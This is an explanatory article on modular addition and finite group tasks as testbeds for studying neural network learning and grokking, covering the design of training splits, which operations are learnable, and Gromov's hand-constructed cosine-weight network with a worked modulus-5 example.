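# Modular arithmetic and finite group tasks as testbeds for neural network learning

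## Why modular arithmetic and finite groups became standard test tasks

Modular arithmetic and finite group tasks are small, artificial problems that researchers use to study how neural networks learn. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually changes the weights until the outputs match a set of worked examples. In these tasks, the network receives two symbols and has to name a third, such as the sum of two hours on a clock face. It trains on some of the possible pairs and is tested on the rest. Because researchers can know everything about the task in advance, they can attribute any surprising result to the network or its training.

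### Clocks and permutations

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, where p = 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. The possible results, from 0 to p − 1, are called residues.

The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p, called the cyclic group of order p. A group is a set with an associative way of combining two elements, an identity element and an inverse for each element. Associative means that (gh)k = g(hk). On a 12-hour clock, the identity is 0, because adding it changes nothing, and the inverse of 5 is 7, because adding both brings the hand back to where it started. The cyclic group is also Abelian, which means that gh = hg for any two elements.

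In non-Abelian groups, the order in which two elements are combined can change the result. The group S3 consists of the six ways of rearranging three objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. S3 is also the group of rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, and some papers describe it that way. S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, has 120 elements and is a common choice for a harder non-Abelian task.

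### Filling in the table

A group of n elements has an operation table with n² entries. The table below is for addition modulo 5, with ten of its 25 entries missing.

| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **a = 1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| **a = 3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | ? | ? | 2 | 3 |

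The fifteen visible entries are the training set and the blanks are the test set, so the training fraction is 60%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made these tasks popular, compares filling in the blanks to solving a Sudoku. The comparison is quite exact, because each element of a group appears once in every row and column of its table. Row 0 above is missing 1 and 4, and column 1 is missing 0 and 1, so the blank where they cross must be 1. The other blank in row 0 must then be 4. That leaves column 4 missing only 1, which must go in row 2. This gives the correct answer, 2 + 4 = 1, without any addition.

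Someone who had only memorized the fifteen visible entries could not fill in that blank. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses the same sum to show that a lookup table and the rule can both fit every training example perfectly, but only the rule extends to 2 + 4.

Actual experiments use larger tables. A modulus of 97 gives 9,409 pairs, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 1,882 of them (20%) for training and the other 7,527 for testing.

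### What goes into the network and what comes out

A reader of the table above recognises the digits, but the network usually receives each element as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Modulo 5, for example, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two different vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding places 3 no nearer to 4 than to 0.

The simplest network that can do the task is a two-layer network, with one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. The number of those neurons, M below, is its width. For each possible answer c it computes a score, the logit:

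$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(c)\,\sigma\big(u_m(a) + v_m(b)\big)$$

Neuron m looks up one number for the first input and one for the second, adds them, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ (such as squaring, or replacing negative values with zero). It then multiplies the result by a separate weight for each logit and adds the product to that logit. Training can set all the u, v and w freely.

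The nonlinear step σ is essential, even for addition modulo 2. There, a + b is 0 for the pairs (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for (0,1) and (1,0). Let D be the logit of 0 minus the logit of 1. To give the right answers, D must be positive on the first two pairs and negative on the other two. Without σ, D is a number that depends on a plus a number that depends on b, so D(0,0) + D(1,1) = D(0,1) + D(1,0). This is impossible because the left side must be positive and the right side negative. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that for any finite group, with encodings shifted to average zero, no linear map takes the encoded inputs to their encoded product.

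Many experiments instead use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It takes the equation as a sequence of four tokens: the first element, the operation sign, the second element and the equals sign. Each token starts as a vector of learned numbers, called its embedding. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, in proportions it computes from the vectors. A small two-layer network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already at that position. The model computes the logits from the final vector at the equals sign.

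The two architectures are identical from this point on. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that gives 97 answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.57, and one that gives the right answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0. Training accuracy is the share of training pairs on which the right answer has the highest logit, and test accuracy is the same share for the rest of the table. Accuracy is a coarse measure. Zhao points out that the probability of the right answer could climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test pair while test accuracy stayed at zero, if one wrong answer always had a slightly higher probability. Careful papers therefore also report the loss or the margin, which is the gap between the logit of the right answer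 and the highest logit of a wrong one.

Most runs also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, so only weights that the loss gradient keeps pushing away from zero stay large.

### Grokking

Grokking means reaching high test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. In the 2022 paper's opening example, a network trained on half of the division table modulo 97 reached near-perfect accuracy on that half within 1,000 weight updates. It took close to a million updates to do as well on the other half.

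Zhao measures the delay as the time to reach a given test accuracy divided by the time to reach the same training accuracy, and warns that raising the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the result. He also objects to calling every late improvement "grokking", because test accuracy that rises gradually alongside training accuracy is ordinary learning, however long it takes.

### From family trees to the 2022 paper

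Researchers were testing neural networks on modular arithmetic well before Power and colleagues, whose work *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) gives as the origin, as far as its authors know. The approach goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 112 facts about two family trees, with one input unit for each person. The network had trouble generalising when more than four facts were missing. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) tested a new method on a ten-number clock with nine operations, such as +3 and −2. After training on 70 of the 90 facts, it completed all the others correctly. It had arranged the numbers in a circle and represented the operations as rotations. Eight years later, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, Sutskever and Hinton used addition and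 multiplication modulo 12, a total of 288 facts. There were no errors with 30 facts held out, 6.8 on average with 60, and 24 with 90.

In the 2010s, most work on algorithmic tasks instead trained networks to copy, reverse and sort sequences or to do arithmetic on long numbers. The networks usually had as many fresh examples as they could use, and were often tested on longer inputs. Power and colleagues went back to a small table with missing entries and kept training well past the point where most people would have stopped. (Paccanaro and Hinton's runs had usually converged within a few hundred updates.) The tasks spread quickly after that. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes modular addition as the most commonly studied function in research on grokking, and modular addition has become just as standard in research that tries to recover algorithms from trained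 weights.

### The attractions and their price

Much of the appeal is that the table is finite. A researcher can test every held-out pair and get the exact test accuracy instead of estimating it from a sample, which is the reason *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) gives for using modular arithmetic. Training and test pairs also come from the same table, so if a network fits the training pairs but fails on the test pairs, the cause cannot be a change in the kind of data, which is a common cause of failure outside the laboratory. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) notes that ordinary datasets are samples from an unknown distribution, whereas these tasks make the full set of cases available.

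The experimenter also knows the true rule and can look for it inside the network, though the rule determines only the answers and not how the network computes them. Earlier work reported two different methods in networks trained on the same addition table. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that these are the same method. If specialists can disagree even when they have the whole table, working out a network's method will presumably be harder for text or images, where nobody can write down the true rule.

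The input symbols don't encode any relationships between the elements, so any circle or cluster in the trained weights must come from the operation table or the architecture rather than from how the numbers were written. Pixels and words have useful similarities built in, which give a network an advantage that it doesn't get on these tasks.

These tasks separate memorising from understanding unusually well. A network that only stores the training pairs gets all of them right but scores roughly at chance on the rest, about 1% for modulus 97, while a network that learns the rule gets every pair right. The separation is not quite perfect, because a network that memorised half of an addition table and learned only that a + b = b + a would get about half of the test pairs right without knowing how to add. The tasks also differ from most real skills, which need both kinds of knowledge. An English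 speaker, for example, has to know the rule for the past tense and remember "went".

Experimenters can easily adjust a task's difficulty by changing the modulus, the operation or the training fraction while keeping the other two fixed. This also makes it easy to work only in the range of settings where an effect appears. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* states that it trains on 20% of the table because, with larger fractions, the networks generalise without the delay it studies.

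Group theory also helps researchers predict what individual neurons will learn. Every finite group has a set of irreducible representations, or irreps, which are ways of writing its elements as matrices that cannot be split into smaller blocks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove for one kind of two-layer network that each neuron almost surely settles on a single irrep and its complex conjugate. Few areas of deep learning have predictions this precise. But the proof assumes training on the complete table, with no entries held out, so it explains which features appear and does not by itself explain generalisation. Natural data also have no known equivalent of irreps to check the neurons against. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend solvable settings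 by analogy with the hydrogen atom, from which physicists learned a great deal about atoms they could not solve. They count modular arithmetic among the promising settings, but concede that each captures only part of how networks learn.

Finally, the experiments need little computing power. A single graphics processor (GPU) is enough, and a run can take minutes, so one group can do the 960 runs behind *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* and check whether a result holds across random seeds. But the networks are much smaller than the large systems that Simon and colleagues hope to explain. The 2022 transformer had about 400,000 weights outside its embeddings, while those systems have hundreds of billions, so any behaviour that appears only at that size will be missing from the small runs.

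## Choosing the operation and how much of its table to show

The choice of operation, modulus or group, and training fraction largely determines whether there will be any delay to study. Most people start from the 2022 design of Power and colleagues and change a few parts.

### The 2022 design

Power and colleagues used a transformer with two layers, vectors of width 128 and four attention heads, and computed the loss only on the answer token. They usually trained it with the optimizer AdamW (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each update used 512 equations, or half the training set if that was smaller, and a run lasted 100,000 updates. They chose the training equations at random and usually ran three seeds. They tuned these settings on modular addition and S5, then tried them on a longer list of operations.

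| Setting | Operations |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 97 | x + y, x − y, x/y |
| Mixed rule modulo 97 | x/y if y is odd, x − y if y is even |
| Polynomials modulo 97 | x² + y², x² + xy + y², x² + xy + y² + x, x³ + xy, x³ + xy² + y |
| Permutations in S5 | xy, and longer products such as xyx |

The well-known division run, which took nearly a million updates to generalise from 50% of the table, used plain Adam with no weight decay instead of the default settings, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. There was very little sign of generalisation in the first 100,000 updates, and the test loss rose for most of that time. With the default settings, the wait should be much shorter.

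Their most useful measurement for planning an experiment comes from S5, whose table has 14,400 entries. They recorded the median number of updates needed to reach 99% test accuracy over seven seeds, with a budget of 500,000 updates. At around 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data (144 equations) raised the median by 40–50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase between 30% and 25%. Fitting the training set took between 1,000 and 10,000 updates throughout. "Did not generalise" in these experiments therefore means only that the network did not generalise within the budget, and near the lower limit of data a modest change in the budget can change the result.

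They also used S5 to compare interventions, including dropout, noise in the weights or updates, different batch sizes and three learning rates. Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. Decaying the weights towards their initial values helped somewhat less than decaying them towards zero. Noise also helped, and the learning rate had to stay within a roughly tenfold range.

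The result also depends on the seed, so we can learn very little from a single run near the limit. In one experiment, S5 networks were trained from different initial weights for a fixed number of updates, chosen so that about half reached high test accuracy. The successful networks tended to sit in flatter regions of the loss (the correlation between accuracy and sharpness was −0.80).

### Addition in disguise

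Since the network sees only arbitrary symbols, renaming the elements does not change the task. This makes some operations that look different on paper identical in practice. Take the nonzero residues modulo 7, each of which is a power of 3:

| Residue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 amounts to adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which leaves 3 after division by 6, and the residue with exponent 3 is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same result, because 20 leaves 6 after division by 7. The multiplication table for nonzero residues modulo 7 is the addition table modulo 6 with new names, and division is subtraction modulo 6. The same holds for any prime p, with p − 1 in place of 6. As expected, Power and colleagues found that x − y and x/y modulo 97 required about the same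 amount of data.

Zero has no exponent, so experimenters must either handle it separately or leave it out. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* leaves it out, which reduces the multiplication table modulo 97 to 9,216 pairs and makes the task equivalent to addition modulo 96 with the elements relabelled. The paper's feedforward networks had a mean delay of 24,800 steps on multiplication and 26,800 on addition. Because the tasks are so alike, these similar delays provide almost no evidence about other operations, although the paper describes multiplication as a qualitatively different task and takes the match as evidence that its findings generalise.

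The idea extends well beyond multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) hypothesises that a standard network will reach 100% test accuracy on any operation of the form

$$h\big(g_1(x) + g_2(y)\big) \bmod p$$

Operations of this form relabel each input, add, and relabel the result. For x² + y² the relabelling is squaring, and for multiplication it is taking exponents. The operation xy + x + y also has this form, because it equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1. The paper tested the idea by training wide two-layer networks on half of the table modulo 97, then adding to the operation one term that breaks the form.

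| Operation | Test accuracy | Extra term | Test accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | + xy | 2.27% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | − x² | 3.93% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | − y | 72.32% |

All six networks fitted their training sets perfectly. The 72% result counts against a sharp line between learnable and unlearnable operations, although the same polynomial got only 2.64% modulo 23. The mixed rule from 2022 is a clearer exception, because the transformer generalised on it even though it cannot be written in this form. The form therefore seems to be a good sign that an operation will be easy to learn, though nobody has proved this, and it is not a requirement.

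### Operations that resist

The standard example of failure is x³ + xy² + y. Power and colleagues saw no generalisation when training on up to 95% of the table. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network on 90% and got no more than 1% test accuracy, which is chance level. He also points out that networks would fail to generalise on most possible tables. There are 97 to the power 9,409 ways to fill in a table modulo 97, and in nearly all of them the visible entries give no information about the missing ones.

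Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, studied the cases in between. They trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 for up to 300,000 steps, starting with 30% of the table and raising the share when 30% was not enough.

| Smallest share that worked | Operations |
|---|---|
| 30% | x + y, x − y, xy, (x + y)², (x − y)², (x + y)² + x + y, x² − y², (x + y)³ |
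| 40% | 2x − y, 2x + 3y, 2x − 3y, x² − y |
| 50% | 2x + y, xy + y, xy − y, (x − y)³ |
| 80% | x² + xy + y² |
| 90% | x³ + xy |
| None | x³ + xy² + y |

Furuta and colleagues explain the pattern among the higher-degree polynomials by whether they factorise into sums or differences of the inputs. This can't be quite right as a general rule, because the hard-to-learn x² + xy + y² does factorise modulo 97, into (x − 35y)(x − 61y). The relabelled-addition form fits better, since every operation in the 30% row has it and none in the last three rows does.

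It doesn't explain the 40% and 50% rows, however. The operation 2x + y is addition with the first input renamed, so for a two-layer network with separate weights for each input, it is exactly as hard as x + y. The transformer used the same embeddings for both inputs and had no positional information, so renaming only one input presumably made the task harder. When the researchers gave it frozen embeddings from a network that had already learned addition, 30% of the table was enough for 2x + y. Power and colleagues had also noticed that symmetric operations needed less data than close relatives that treat the inputs differently, and they suspected that this was partly because a transformer can easily ignore position. Difficulty depends on both the operation and the network. For x² + xy + y², Gromov's two-layer network reached about 97% test accuracy with 73% of the table, but needed more than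 95% of the table to get everything right.

The other tasks in the training set can also change the result. Furuta and colleagues found that addition, subtraction and multiplication all failed with 30% of each table shown when one network was trained on them together, though each had worked alone. Yet x² + xy + y² succeeded at 30% when trained alongside x² + y² and (x + y)².

A network can also fail because it cannot express the operation, and this shows up in its training accuracy. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, study networks that receive each residue as a point on a circle and whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power k. They prove that such a network can represent mx + ny, for small non-negative m and n, only if m + n = k. With k = 2, it learns x + y almost at once but cannot fit even the training entries for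 x − y, however wide it is. The criterion correctly predicted the outcome of 99.8% of 585 runs on 39 operations. An ordinary network memorised all 39 operations.

### Prime and composite moduli

Nearly every paper uses a prime modulus, often 97 or 113. Gromov notes that addition doesn't require one, and training on multiplication modulo 97 without zeros is in effect training on addition modulo 96, which is not prime.

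Division by every nonzero number requires a prime modulus. Modulo 12, 3 × 4 and 3 × 8 are both 0, so 0 divided by 3 has more than one answer and 1 divided by 3 has none. Composite moduli also allow partial solutions to addition. A network could learn only whether the sum is odd or even modulo 12 and double its accuracy from one in twelve to one in six. A prime modulus rules out such partial solutions because its additive group has no subgroups except the trivial one and itself. A prime is therefore better for producing a clean jump in accuracy, while a modulus with many factors might be better for studying learning in stages.

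### How large a share

Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rose more or less together when the training set held a large enough share of the table. Test accuracy typically lagged far behind only when the share was close to the smallest that worked. Below that share, the network does not generalize within the training budget. Gromov found this lower limit hard to locate because runs close to it take so long. The limit also depends on the optimizer, so it is sensible to try several shares with the intended optimizer before choosing one.

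A random split is good enough to give every row, column and answer entries in both the training and test sets. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proves that for a large prime p, this happens with probability above 1 − 2/√p. In practice the probability is far higher than this bound. When 20% of the table modulo 97 is used for training, the chance that some row, column or answer has no training entry is around one in ten million.

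The share of the table used for training varies widely among recent papers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 50% for all four arithmetic operations, and *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which writes its sums as text, also uses half. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) uses 40% for its main results and 60% and 70% for others. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses 60%. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses 50–60% of a table first halved by keeping only pairs with a > b.

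| Source | Modulus | Training share | Training pairs | Pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | 31 | 60% | about 577 | 19 |
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | 97 | 20% | 1,882 | 19 |
| Chou and colleagues | 113, a > b only | 50–60% | 3,164–3,797 | 28–34 |
| *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* | 113 | 40% | about 5,108 | 45 |
| *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* | 97 | 50% | 4,704 | 48 |

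The first two rows show very different shares of the table, but both give the network about 19 examples of each answer, so percentages are a poor way to compare experiments with different moduli. Gromov found that the smallest workable share falls as the modulus grows, and the theorems on sample size discussed later help explain why.

Comparisons between delayed and undelayed runs also need care. On S5, Chou and colleagues train on 40–42% of the table to get a delay and 75% to avoid one, but they also change the initial scale of the output layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the split. It also helps to define grokking beforehand. *Grokking Can Be Steered* counts a run as grokking only if test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training set) after training accuracy reaches 100%.

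Training on random answers is a good control. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) trains on 30% and 40% of an addition table, then repeats the 30% run on the same split with random answers. The network can memorise these but has no rule to learn, so test accuracy clearly above chance would suggest a bug. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to only some training equations with answers from others. Up to 1,000 replacements made little difference, but 2,000 or 3,000 did serious harm.

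### Swapped pairs

A random split of an addition table often puts a pair such as (3, 8) in the training set and its mirror image, (8, 3), in the test set. The fraction of test pairs whose mirror image is in the training set roughly equals the fraction of the table used for training.

Some networks benefit from this immediately. The model in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking* (2026) first adds the embeddings of the two inputs, so its output is the same for both orders, and it gets the second order right as soon as it memorises the first. The feedforward networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* have the same design. In that paper's main example, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps before the jump. This is almost exactly the share of test pairs that appear in training in reverse order, so leakage almost certainly explains the plateau, though not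 the later rise to 99%. The paper calls the plateau near chance, but chance is about 1%.

Networks that process the inputs separately have to learn that a + b = b + a. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) compared a network's answers to a + b and b + a on its training data, and found that under standard training the network did not follow this rule until it grokked. Penalising differences between the two outputs made it generalise sooner.

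The obvious remedy is to keep (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, but this can prevent grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* tested it on addition modulo 97, using the 2022 transformer, half of the table and otherwise unchanged settings. Over ten seeds, test accuracy stayed low and the model never grokked. Grokking gradually reappeared as the share of mirror pairs kept together fell from 100% towards 70%. An ordinary random split keeps about 50% together. The "disjoint-pair" split in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* does not apply this remedy, because it shuffles ordered pairs.

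Simple counting explains much of the result, though the paper attributes it to the geometry of the weights that give a low loss. A random half of the table includes about 75% of the sums in at least one order. If mirror pairs stay together, half of the table includes only 50% of the sums, so the network has considerably less to learn from. The paper similarly argues that the number of training examples is a misleading measure of how much information they carry.

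Chou and colleagues did get grokking from 50% of their pairs (3,164 of 6,328), using a larger modulus and a network that adds its embeddings. They avoided leakage altogether by keeping only one order of each pair. To stay comparable with earlier work, an experimenter can keep the random split and report test accuracy separately for pairs whose reverse is in the training set and pairs whose reverse is not.

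### Training on the whole table

Theorists often avoid the problem by not splitting the table. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) defines its modular addition data set as all p² pairs, and He and colleagues do the same in their proof. Using every pair preserves the group's symmetry, which a random split breaks differently each time, and makes the mathematics far more manageable. However, a feature found this way must also appear in a run with missing entries before anyone can attribute generalisation to it.

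## Writing down a working two-layer network by hand

In 2023, Gromov published a formula for the weights of a network that adds modulo p, so the network needs no training. The formula applies to the two-layer network described earlier, with squaring as the nonlinear function σ. Much of the later work on what trained networks learn compares its results with this formula.

Squaring is useful because it lets a network multiply. A neuron can only add its two inputs, but (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, so two neurons that add and square can produce a product. Multiplying two waves, in turn, adds their angles:

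$$\cos A \cos B = \tfrac12\cos(A+B) + \tfrac12\cos(A-B)$$

Angles repeat after a full turn, just as integers modulo p repeat after p steps. If a and b each set an angle, the network can therefore compute a + b modulo p by multiplying sines and cosines of those angles.

### Cosine weights and the waves they make

Gromov gives each neuron a frequency k and three phases, α, β and γ:

$$u(a)=\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p}+\alpha\right),\quad v(b)=\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p}+\beta\right),\quad w(c)=\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{p}+\gamma\right)$$

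The frequency is the number of full waves that fit into the residues 0 to p − 1, and a phase shifts its wave sideways. For odd p there are (p − 1)/2 useful frequencies, because k and p − k give the same waves. Call the three angles in the brackets A, B and C. The neuron adds the first two cosines and squares the result:

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A-B)+\cos(A+B)$$

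Only the last term contains a + b. To get the logit of an answer c, the network multiplies everything by the output weight cos C. By the product rule above, the last term becomes

$$\tfrac12\cos(A+B-C)+\tfrac12\cos(A+B+C), \qquad A+B-C=\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)+\alpha+\beta-\gamma$$

The phase condition, γ = α + β, sets the output phase to the sum of the input phases. This removes all three phases from the wave in A + B − C, so the neuron adds ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the logit of c. At the right answer, a + b − c is 0 modulo p, so every neuron contributes the maximum of ½, whatever its frequency and phases.

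Multiplying out the rest gives eight more waves, each containing α or β. For example, the constant 1 becomes a wave with phase α + β, and cos(A − B) becomes one wave with phase −2β and another with phase 2α. Gromov chooses α and β at random for each neuron, so these leftover waves have random phases and mostly cancel. With N neurons, the phase-free waves add N/2 to the output for the right answer, while the leftover waves typically add an amount that grows only as √N.

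(Gromov also gives a version with complex weights, in which squaring leaves only two unwanted terms. The network of Kam and colleagues, which receives points on a circle as its inputs, needs no random phases at all. With squaring, three neurons are enough for anything it can represent.)

The phase-free waves also have to cancel at the wrong answers. Writing s for a + b − c, they do so because of a Fourier identity for odd p:

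$$\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k s}{p}\right)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{p-1}{2} & \text{if } s = 0 \bmod p\\[2pt] -\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second line holds because arrows spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero. Their horizontal parts are 1, for the arrow at angle zero, and two copies of each cosine in the sum, so the cosines must add up to −½.

The only approximate step is the cancellation of the leftover waves, which becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built these networks for modulus 97 with 40 sets of random phases. The average accuracy was 20% with 16 neurons, 62% with 32, 96% with 64 and 99.97% with 128. Once all 48 frequencies are in use, extra neurons repeat them with different phases, which Gromov describes as redundancy that improves the interference.

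### Modulus 5, exactly

The cancellation is exact if the phases α and β each take the values 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ of a turn. In each leftover wave, at least one phase appears multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. As that phase steps through its four values, the wave takes either four evenly spaced positions or two opposite ones, which sum to zero.

The 16 pairs of phases give only eight distinct neurons, because adding half a turn to both α and β flips the sign of the hidden sum, which squaring undoes, and adds a full turn to γ, which changes nothing. All 16 pairs would contribute 16 × ½ = 8 times cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the eight distinct neurons contribute half of that, 4 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

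For p = 5, the frequencies are 1 and 2, so the network has 16 neurons. Here is how the eight neurons of frequency 1 compute 2 + 4 = 1 (mod 5), the missing entry from the table at the start.

| α (turns) | β (turns) | Hidden sum | Squared | Weight to answer 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.500 | 0.250 | 0.309 | 0.077 |
| 0 | ¼ | 0.142 | 0.020 | −0.951 | −0.019 |
| 0 | ½ | −1.118 | 1.250 | −0.309 | −0.386 |
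| 0 | ¾ | −1.760 | 3.098 | 0.951 | 2.946 |
| ¼ | 0 | −0.279 | 0.078 | −0.951 | −0.074 |
| ¼ | ¼ | 0.363 | 0.132 | −0.309 | −0.041 |
| ¼ | ½ | −0.897 | 0.804 | 0.951 | 0.765 |
| ¼ | ¾ | −1.539 | 2.368 | 0.309 | 0.732 |

The contributions add up to 4. No single neuron knows the answer, and four of the eight push against it. Doing the same for every answer and for frequency 2 gives the full set of logits:

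| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.24 | 4 | 1.24 | −3.24 | −3.24 |
| Frequency 2 | −3.24 | 4 | −3.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Logit | −2 | 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The logits depend only on a + b − c, so for all 25 pairs the right answer gets a logit of 8 and each wrong answer gets −2. With this margin of 10, the softmax gives the right answer a probability of about 99.98%.

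Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that an exact solution exists, using the same eight neurons per frequency, written with sines and cosines. For odd p, this solution needs 4(p − 1) neurons, or 384 for modulus 97. The construction with random phases needs about a third as many because accuracy only requires the correct logit to be the highest, while the exact solution also makes all the wrong logits equal.

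### Why several frequencies help

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer for p = 5. In the table above, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a logit of 4 and each wrong answer at most 1.24. But the margin shrinks as p grows. If one frequency has amplitude 1, the closest wrong answer is 1/p of a turn away, so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/p), which is about 0.69 for p = 5 but only 0.002 for p = 97. Raising the margin for p = 97 to 1 would require logits nearly 480 times larger. Since each logit is a sum of products of three weights, every weight would have to be almost eight times larger, which weight decay discourages.

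Adding a second frequency makes the margin much larger. When the answer is off by one modulo 97, the wave of frequency 1 turns by less than 4 degrees, but a wave of frequency 10 turns by 37 degrees. Using both, each with amplitude 1, raises the margin to about 0.20. With all 48 frequencies at that amplitude, the right answer scores 48 and every wrong one scores −½, so the margin is 48.5, or about 1 per unit of total amplitude.

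For a composite modulus, some frequencies cannot single out the correct answer on their own at any amplitude. Modulo 12, a wave of frequency 3 takes the same value at c, c + 4 and c + 8, so it leaves those three answers tied.

### Other operations

The neurons only look up a number for each input, so the formula does not depend on what the inputs mean. To compute f₁(a) + f₂(b), Gromov replaces a with f₁(a) in the first cosine and b with f₂(b) in the second, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. For example, for a² + b², the weight for a is cos(2πka²/p + α).

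An outer function F, as in F(f₁(a) + f₂(b)), changes the output weights instead. The network should output c when the inner sum is F⁻¹(c), so Gromov replaces c with F⁻¹(c) in those weights. This works perfectly if F is invertible. If each answer has k inverses, the formula can use only one, and the accuracy falls to about 1/k. For (a + b)² modulo 97, every nonzero square has two roots. The formula is right when a + b is 0 or one of the 48 chosen roots, or 49 of the 97 possible sums, and Gromov reports an accuracy of about 51%.

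This loss comes from the formula and is easily repaired by making the output weight for c the sum of the cosines for all its roots. Modulo 5, the answer 1 has the roots 1 and 4. When a + b = 4, the root 1 contributes −2 to the logit for answer 1 and the root 4 contributes 8, for a total of 6, while no other answer gets more than 0. Trained networks seem to do something similar. In Gromov's plots for (a + b)², the output neurons of a trained network respond along lines for both square roots, while the formula's output neurons respond along the line for only one. The operation (2x + 3y)⁴ modulo 97 has four branches, so the one-branch formula would score about 26%, but the trained network in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* got everything right.

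Gromov's networks also learned multiplication, but he had no formula for the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives one. It relabels each nonzero residue with its exponent, as in the previous section, and uses the cosine weights for addition modulo p − 1. An extra neuron handles zero by receiving a 1 from every input that is 0 and connecting only to the answer 0. Zeros contribute nothing to the other neurons.

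With N neurons, the paper multiplies each cosine weight by 2/(N − 1) to the power −1/3, but the derivation in its appendix needs the power +1/3, so the sign is worth checking before copying the formula. With the printed sign, pairs without a zero would still give the right answer, because making all the cosine neurons larger does not change which answer scores highest. But for pairs with a zero, the leftover waves would outweigh the extra neuron.

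To add S numbers at once, the paper's network raises the hidden sum to the power S instead of squaring it, and its output phase is the sum of all S input phases. One of the resulting waves is again free of phases, but the number of leftover waves grows exponentially with S, and so does the width needed for the phase-free wave to outweigh them. Training can find such solutions for small cases. A network with 5,000 neurons, trained on half of all sums of four numbers modulo 11, grokked and ended up with periodic weights.

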